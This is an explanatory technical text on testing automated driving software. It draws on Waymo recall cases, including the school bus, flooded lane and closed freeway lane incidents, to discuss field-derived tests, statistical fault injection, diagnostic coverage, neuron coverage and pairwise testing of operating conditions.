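The school bus case shows how a change in one module can create a failure in another. Waymo's cars have a function that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. After this change, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

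According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known event occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then proceeded before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event by monitoring its own fleet. It later linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions.

A closed-loop test could have exposed the problem before release. The tester places a stopped school bus on the road with its lights flashing and its stop arm out for a minute. The car passes the test only if it stays stopped until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. The test has to continue after the car stops, because that is when the failure occurred. It also has to run on the complete software, because the function for priority vehicles had not changed and a team that retested only changed modules would have skipped that function.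 A test of prediction accuracy alone might have shown an improvement.

Useful variations include the side from which the car approaches, the number of lanes, how long children take to board and whether another vehicle waits behind the car. The traffic rule is well known, so an engineer could have derived the test and these variations from the rule or by error guessing, without a recorded incident.

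Waymo changed the software so that getting out of another vehicle's way no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus. It installed the update on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, six to eight weeks after the first known event.

### A flooded lane

The wrong decision in the school bus case began with a prediction, but in April 2026 a Waymo car had the right information about a flooded road and still planned badly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes the first incident, in which an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit.

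Testers can examine this planning fault by adding a flooded area to the road description that the planner receives and checking whether the car stops before reaching it. They don't need to simulate water in camera images. Speed is the most important value to vary, because a test only at city speeds might have missed the fault. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop from 25 mph but 40 metres from 40 mph. If perception reports the water 60 metres ahead, the car at 40 mph has 20 metres, or about 1.1 seconds, before it must start braking.

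The test set also needs shallow puddles, which the car should not stop for. Otherwise, developers could pass every test by making the car brake for any wet patch, which is dangerous on a fast road.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and immediately restricted where and when they drive in bad weather and changed their maps. These restrictions make the cars less likely to encounter a flood but do not correct the planner's decision. They also seem to have been insufficient. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that in May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

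### Closed lanes before and after a fix

One objection to field-derived tests is that they protect only against the last failure. Waymo's freeway incidents allow a rough check of this, because the company changed its software after one series of incidents and similar ones followed. The dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) and, for the autumn, from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

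| Date in 2026 | What happened | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones | Temporary freeway restrictions and better handling of known closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | New restrictions, then a recall |
| 16 to 29 June | No incidents listed | Software update; freeway driving resumed on 25 June |
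| 1 October to 9 November | 11 incidents in closed lanes | Freeway rides suspended, then a second recall |

The spring incidents had more than one cause. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the closure signs. In the Bay Area, they failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A test that replayed only the Phoenix events would have had no gap between cones and no competing hazard, so a car could have passed it and still repeated the 18 May mistake.

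The June update addressed construction zones in general, not just one scene. It improved the recognition of these zones and gave them higher priority. It also made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in one, which can help even when recognition is uncertain. Remote staff could also do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

The problem came back anyway when three cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November, according to Kelety (2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The next day, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. This kind of rolling roadblock closes the road without signs or cones, so a test library with many construction zones may still not include it. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. Waymo was still working on a remedy when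 it filed the second recall.

These incidents support the objection, but they do not show that the June update was useless. Without freeway mileage from before and after the update, nobody outside the company can tell whether closed-lane incidents became rarer. The number of vehicles is also a poor measure of how many different situations caused trouble. The 13 spring entries came from only three dates. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so seven entries on one day may yield only one or two distinct tests.

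### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

School bus violations also continued after the fix. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations by 1 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the August software change, so at least eight in Austin had another cause or one that Waymo had not yet established.

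*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

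Fault injection could reveal this weakness. The tester treats the remote assistant's answer as an input, changes it from "Yes" to "No", and checks whether the car still compares it with what its own sensors detect. If the two conflict, the car could keep waiting and ask a second person. A replay of the September event would not have revealed the weakness, because no remote assistant gives a wrong answer in it.

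Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car's behaviour would have met a pass criterion based on what surrounding traffic did, so the criterion has to come from the law.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the 2025 fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is some evidence that later changes worked, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it.

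### Testing the cause instead of the scene

Engineers can broaden a field-derived test by building it around the cause of the failure. The second recall that Waymo filed in November 2026 involved a failure they could test this way. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), a car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed a software update by 6 November.

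The narrow test repeats that intersection with the same officer and the same obstruction. If the car failed because it stopped obeying an instruction once it could no longer see the person who gave it, it could make the same mistake when, for example, a lorry hides a school bus's stop arm or a van passes in front of a road worker holding a stop sign. Testers can write both cases before any car fails in them, and vary how long the view stays blocked. They also need cases in which the officer waves the car on after the view clears, because a car that remembers an old instruction for too long will block the intersection.

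## How much of the fault and condition space the tests cover

A test that targets a cause covers more situations than a replay of one scene, but engineers also need to know what their tests as a whole leave out. They usually describe this in terms of coverage, which has four meanings in this field.

| What the tester counts | Out of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faults injected | All faults in the fault model | 9,604 of the 800 million single-bit flips in a network with 25 million weights, or 0.0012% |
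| Faults that a safety mechanism catches | The faults injected | 990 of 1,000 harmful flips, or 99% |
| Operating conditions tested | All conditions in the operational design domain | 16 of 20 combinations of weather and light, or 80% |
| Neurons that the test images activate | All neurons in the network | 900 of 1,000, or 90% |

A high value on one of these measures is weak evidence of a high value on the others. A test set can activate every neuron without containing any images taken in fog. A campaign that injects a tiny share of the possible faults may still estimate the average failure rate well.

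### How many faults to inject

Testers who inject faults at random usually take the number from a formula in *Statistical Fault Injection* (Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues, 2009):

n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. The constant t depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95%. Testers who have no estimate of p set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

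Zhao and colleagues put the number of possible double bit flips in a driver-assistance system at 53 billion. That figure is probably too high, but a lower one would hardly change the number of injections needed. For a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, the formula gives 9,604 injections for both 53 billion and 2.9 billion sites. The size of the population matters only when it is small. With 10,000 possible faults, the tester needs 4,899 injections.

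A margin of error of a few percentage points can be too wide to measure rare hazards. Schmedding and colleagues injected 1,000 random double flips into each of their two driving networks, planning for a margin of 3 points. In OpenPilot, 0.6% of these flips made the car leave its lane dangerously, which is far smaller than the planned margin. Six events in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 1.3%.

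Rare classes of fault are even harder to cover. A class that occupies one site in a million has 53,000 members among 53 billion sites, but 9,604 random injections have only about a 1% chance of hitting any of them. A 95% chance requires about 3 million injections. These would take 12 days of single-core computing at a third of a second each, as in the offline tests by Hegde and colleagues, or 51 years at nine minutes per simulated drive.

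### One average for the whole network

In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues checked the formula against complete campaigns on two small image classifiers. They fixed every bit of every weight first at 0 and then at 1, and ran 10,000 test images each time. This took about 37 days for ResNet-20 and 54 days for MobileNetV2. They then tried four sampling plans, each designed for a margin of error of 1 percentage point at 99% confidence, and calculated the average margin for the individual layers.

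| Plan | ResNet-20: injections | Margin per layer | MobileNetV2: injections | Margin per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 17,174,144 | – | 141,029,376 | – |
| One sample for the whole network | 16,625 | 1.57 | 16,639 | 3.28 |
| One sample per layer | 307,650 | 0.19 | 838,988 | 0.01 |
| One per bit position in each layer, p = 0.5 | 4,885,760 | 0.06 | 14,894,400 | 0.001 |
| The same, with p estimated for each bit | 207,837 | 0.08 | 778,951 | 0.008 |

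A single sample of faults for the whole of ResNet-20 puts only 27 injections into the first layer. If 2% of the faults in that layer were critical, those injections would find about 0.5 critical faults on average, and the tester might well conclude that the layer is safe.

Ruospo and colleagues call this plan statistically invalid because the formula assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. The objection applies to comparisons between layers. They acknowledge that the sample still gives a sound average for the whole network. Each random draw has the same chance of picking a critical fault, however unevenly those faults are spread.

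The percentages also depend on the fault model. Fixing a bit at 0 has no effect if the bit is already 0, so exactly half of the faults in these campaigns changed nothing. The critical rate for bit flips in the same networks should be about twice as high.

The last plan in the table needs the fewest injections of those that sample each layer or bit position separately. It estimates p for each bit position from how much flipping that bit changes the weights on average, and scales the result to between 0 and 0.5. Taken literally, the formula assigns no injections to the bit with the smallest effect. This is probably harmless for the lowest fraction bit, but the plan then relies on an assumption that the campaign should test.

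### Putting the injections where results vary

The effect of a flip depends on the stored value as well as the bit position. Flipping the top exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous but turns 3.0 into almost zero, because that bit is already 1 in any number from 2 upwards. Weights are usually small, so the drop to almost zero matters mainly for intermediate results, which can be much larger.

Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this to reduce the number of injections:

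1. They run the undamaged network and record how often each value occurs in each layer.
2. For each layer and bit position, a program splits the range of values into intervals in which a flip has a similar numerical effect. It finds at most about 15.
3. The program gives each interval a risk score r between 0 and 1, based on how far a flip moves the value.
4. It distributes the injections in proportion to W √(r(1 − r)), where W is the share of values in the interval.
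5. After the injections, it weights the failure rate of each interval by W and adds them up.

The formula in step 4 assigns few injections to intervals where the result is nearly certain. Suppose half of the flips in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number cause a failure and no other flips do. The average failure rate is then 1.56%. Estimating it to within 0.1 percentage points at 95% confidence takes about 59,000 injections if they are spread over all the bits, but only about 940 if all of them target the top exponent bit. The tester would still need some injections in the other 31 bits to confirm that they are harmless.

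Bires and colleagues needed on average 44.9 times fewer injections for intermediate results, and 11.2 times fewer for weights, than an earlier method that estimates p for each bit. The largest reduction was 72.1-fold. Their estimates were also more accurate on a small network where they could inject every fault in the intermediate results for 5,000 images. But r measures numerical change, not the probability of a wrong output. If r predicts that probability poorly in some layer, the real margin of error will be wider than planned, so testers should recalculate the margin from the observed failures.

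*ISimDL* (2023) compares random sampling of faults with a guided search for dangerous ones. About 80% of the faults chosen by the guided search caused errors, but it reached only about 20% of the fault space. Random sampling could reach the whole space but mostly picked harmless faults. The paper proposes importance sampling, which starts with the faults most likely to cause errors and can continue into the rest of the space.

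Results from guided fault injection are a poor estimate of the average hazard rate unless the tester adjusts for how likely the targeted faults are. Schmedding and colleagues found hazards in 22.7% of runs when they damaged the 50 most important weights in OpenPilot's network, compared with 2.6% for random weights. The network has 5.8 million weights, so those 50 contribute about 0.0002 percentage points to the average hazard rate. They are a good place to look for failures or add protection, but a safety case cannot use 22.7% as the probability that a random flip causes a hazard.

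### What a run of zero hazards proves

If the hazard rate per injection is p, the probability of seeing no hazard in n independent injections is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, the rule of three. None of the 5,000 random injections by Jha and colleagues caused a hazard, so the rate is at most 3/5,000, or 0.06%, with 95% confidence.

The bound holds only for the mix of faults and scenes in the sample. The guided search in the same study found 460 hazards, which does not contradict the bound because the random campaigns included other scenes and other faults, such as bit flips in the graphics processor. A tester can get a bound for those bit flips alone by counting only the runs that injected them. With 2,400 such runs, the bound is 0.125%.

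Jha and colleagues do not treat program crashes and hangs as hazards because they expect a backup system to handle them. If nobody has tested that backup, the outcome of these runs is unknown, and they should not count towards a result of zero hazards.

Multiplying the bound by the rate at which such faults occur gives a rate per hour. If the car's processor suffers one relevant flip every 1,000 hours, a bound of 0.06% per flip allows up to one hazard every 1.7 million hours. Showing a rate below one in 100 million hours would require 300,000 injections without a hazard and a trustworthy figure for the flip rate.

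### The share of faults that a safety mechanism catches

ISO 26262 uses diagnostic coverage to judge how well a safety mechanism deals with random hardware faults. Efody, in *Whose fault is it?*, gives the formula for residual faults, meaning dangerous faults that get past the mechanism:

diagnostic coverage = (1 − λ_rf / λ) × 100%

Here λ_rf is the rate of residual faults and λ is the rate of all faults in the component. The related single-point fault metric also subtracts dangerous faults that have no mechanism.

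The denominator includes faults that would have done no harm. Suppose a tester injects 1,000 equally likely faults, of which 900 disappear on their own, and the mechanism catches 60 of the 100 dangerous ones that remain. The formula gives a diagnostic coverage of 96%, although the mechanism catches only 60% of the dangerous faults. Geissler and colleagues reported that over 99% of silent corruptions triggered their range check, but they counted only harmful faults, so their figure is not comparable with a diagnostic coverage of 99%.

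Efody, who worked for a supplier of chip design software, estimates these rates by flipping randomly chosen signals at random moments in existing chip simulations. If the result clearly meets the target, testing can stop, and if it clearly misses, engineers have to improve the mechanism. Results near the target require more injections. For example, if the target is 99% and a mechanism misses 8 of 1,000 faults, its measured coverage is 99.2%, but the true value could be anywhere from 98.4% to 99.7%. Showing that it meets the target takes about 10,000 injections. If the mechanism had missed only 2 of the first 1,000 faults, those 1,000 injections would have been enough.

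Equal numbers of injections do not represent equal risks. Efody warns that a rare type of cell with a very high fault rate may need extra injections to appear in the sample at all. Statisticians have long had methods for such cases. For example, *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection* (Cukier, Powell and Ariat, 1999) estimates the coverage of fault-tolerance mechanisms from samples drawn separately from different groups of faults.

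Whether a safety mechanism catches a fault can also depend on the fault's exact parameters. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after three late object lists in a row. A test that delays every list will trigger the alarm, but a fault that delays two of every three lists never will. Munaro, Turalija and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Fault Injection Test Case Generation in Practice*, argue that testers should search for the worst-case parameters and repeat the search when the system changes. They did this on a hardware bench for two safety mechanisms in MotionWise, a commercial software layer for vehicle computers. A search that finds no gap increases confidence in a mechanism, but it does not measure the mechanism's diagnostic coverage, because the cases tested are not a random sample.

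### Neuron coverage

For ordinary software, testers measure which parts of the program a test has executed. Salay and Czarnecki count three such measures for software units in Part 6 of ISO 26262 and two for integration. These measures are almost uninformative for a neural network, because its program performs the same multiplications and additions for every image. A single photograph of an empty road can therefore execute nearly every line.

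Neuron coverage replaces lines of code with neurons, the units that produce the network's intermediate results. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test image:

neuron coverage = neurons whose largest output exceeds t / all neurons

The threshold is arbitrary, and a low one lets a few images cover most of the network. Researchers have proposed several finer measures. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training images into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and the range has ten sections, test outputs of 0.5, 0.7 and 9.2 cover two of them. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the training range. Surprise adequacy measures calculate how far the whole pattern of neuron outputs for an image lies from the patterns seen in training.

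Published experiments disagree on whether test sets with higher neuron coverage find more failures. Adding images usually raises both coverage and the number of failures found, so the two tend to rise together even if coverage is useless for choosing images. A fair experiment therefore compares sets of the same size. It also has to use images that a person can still interpret, since random noise can activate unusual neurons without revealing anything about driving.

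A more basic problem is that full neuron coverage also doesn't show that the tests include the dangerous situations. A detector may miss a wheelchair user at dusk while every neuron stays within the range that ordinary pedestrians produce. The failure then comes from the combination of neuron outputs, and 1,000 neurons that are each on or off have 2^1000 possible combinations.

Low neuron coverage is more informative than high coverage, particularly in fault injection. Many networks set negative intermediate results to zero. If a neuron's output is zero for every test image, a bit flip in a weight that multiplies it normally changes nothing, and the tester records the fault as masked. On a road that activates the neuron, the same flip might move the planned path. Neuron coverage can therefore help testers choose images for an injection campaign.

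Boundary coverage also picks out the images on which a range check such as Ranger may alter correct values. Developers of the check need these images in their tests.

### Combinations of operating conditions

Testing every combination of operating conditions quickly requires too many tests. A common compromise is pairwise testing, in which the tester chooses combinations so that every pair of values from two different conditions appears together at least once. The idea is that one or two particular conditions are enough to trigger most software faults.

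Suppose a camera detector has to work in three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and with three states of the lens. There are 27 combinations, but nine tests cover all the pairs:

| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Clean lens | Drops on lens | Mud on lens |
| Dusk | Drops on lens | Mud on lens | Clean lens |
| Night | Mud on lens | Clean lens | Drops on lens |

Each state of the lens, including mud, appears once with each kind of light and once with each kind of weather. Pairwise coverage is 100%, but the tests cover only 9 of the 27 possible triples and leave out fog at dusk with mud on the lens.

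This gap matters for learned perception because small losses of contrast can add up. A detector may cope with any two of dusk, fog and mud but fail with all three. The experts in Hawkins' stop-sign example worried about the combination of fog, low light and an obscured sign. His six conditions form 1,728 combinations and 183 pairs of values. Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, because two of the conditions have four levels each and so form 16 pairs. But fog, light and obscuration have 36 combinations, so 16 tests would include fewer than half of them. A sensible test set would cover all the pairs and add the combinations of three that experts suspect could cause failures.

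One image per combination is also too few for a detector that makes occasional mistakes. By the rule of three, showing a miss rate below 1% takes 300 independent images without a miss. Doing this for each combination would take 4,800 images for 16 combinations and more than half a million for all 1,728.

A coverage percentage depends on the list of conditions. If the list has only one value for fog, a single test in thin mist covers it. If the list omits fog, as in Sahu and Carlan's railway data, coverage can reach 99.7% without a foggy image. Field events are a useful check on the list. When a car fails in a situation that the listed conditions cannot describe, such as a rolling roadblock, the tester should add a condition as well as another test.

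### Comparing test generators

Fault injection test generators also aim for different kinds of coverage. Benkendorf, Ganahl and Munaro (2025), in *An ISO 26262-Derived Evaluation Methodology for Automated Fault Injection Test Case Generators*, argue that published evaluations do not allow direct comparisons of these generators. Experiments are often impossible to reproduce, most metrics suit only one use case, and many evaluations do not report how the generated tests are distributed. They also knew of no suitable framework for comparing generators.

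For DriveFI, Jha and colleagues report that 82% of the selected faults caused a hazard. For STAFI, Zhao and colleagues report 29.56 times as many critical faults as a baseline. These figures are not enough to tell which generator a carmaker should use, because the first is a share of the selected tests and the second is a ratio to another method, measured on a different driving system with different faults.

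Benkendorf and colleagues propose metrics derived from ISO 26262 that do not depend on the use case. The metrics measure the criticality, distribution and coverage of the generated tests, and an open-source tool calculates them. Distribution matters because a generator can score well by finding the same failure repeatedly. Suppose 90 of generator A's 100 tests cause a hazard, all by deleting the same pedestrian at nearly the same moment. Generator B's 100 tests cause only 30 hazards, but these involve ten different faults spread over the drive, so B gives developers more to fix.

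They tried the method on an industry-oriented system and conclude that it helps engineers choose the right balance between coverage and efficiency for their case. For learned perception, engineers would still have to define the space of faults and scenes over which the tool measures coverage, and two companies that define it differently will get different coverage percentages from the same generator.

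### Simulated faults and real ones

Ruospo and colleagues compared a sample with a complete campaign. This measures only the sampling error, because both use the same simulated faults and share any mistake in the fault model. Bires and colleagues say they did not aim to judge how realistic the faults are. They describe radiation tests as highly realistic but expensive, since they need the finished device and a special facility. Detailed simulation of the chip can also represent faults more faithfully than software injection, but it is slow and requires a low-level model of the hardware. Real faults may flip several related bits, which a campaign of independent single-bit flips leaves out.

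None of the driving simulation studies described in earlier sections checked their hazard rates against faults in cars on the road. Such a check would be difficult because silent data corruption, by definition, leaves no alarm in the car's logs. Engineers could instead place the onboard computer in a particle beam while it drives a simulated car, then use software to inject faults into the same computer on the same routes. If both methods produced similar shares of crashes, wrong commands and hazards, software injection, which is cheaper, would be a reasonable substitute for the beam for that processor and program.

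Researchers have directly compared synthetic and real versions of some other disturbances, with mixed results. Agnihotri and colleagues found that synthetic snow was a good guide to how networks rank in real snow, but synthetic fog was a poor guide to how they rank in real fog. FaultGene's generated tests were similar to those on its hardware bench, but both sets ran in a simulator. Their similarity therefore shows that the language model reproduced the engineers' tests, not that either set matches what happens on the road.

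If simulated and real tests rank two detectors in the same order, that may be enough to choose between them, but for a safety case the simulated and real failure rates have to agree at least roughly.

### Several kinds of test on one system

It is also hard to judge from the studies so far whether different families of test find different failures, even when the studies concern the same product. Rubaiyat and colleagues corrupted sensor data in OpenPilot 0.4.2, while Zhao and colleagues flipped weight bits in versions 0.8.9 and 0.10.3. The DriveFI experiments used Apollo 3.0, and Kim and colleagues used Apollo 7.0 when they searched for dangerous traffic. If a failure appears in one study and not in another, the reason may be the software version, the scenes or the type of test.

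Schmedding and colleagues came closer to a combined test. They damaged important weights in one driving network and ran it on a curved road, a straight road and a turn at an intersection, in several kinds of weather. Their results show how a computing fault interacts with operating conditions, but the study did not include late data, interference or failures from the field.

If several teams tested the same software version, each with a different method, the overlap between their results would indicate how many causes of failure they had all missed. Suppose fault injection finds 20 causes, error guessing finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Fault injection has then found two thirds of the causes that error guessing found. If it has also found two thirds of all causes, there are about 30 in total. The two lists together contain 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

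This estimate assumes that the two methods work independently and that every cause is equally easy to find. In practice, both methods will tend to find the obvious causes, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so five is closer to a minimum than a best guess.
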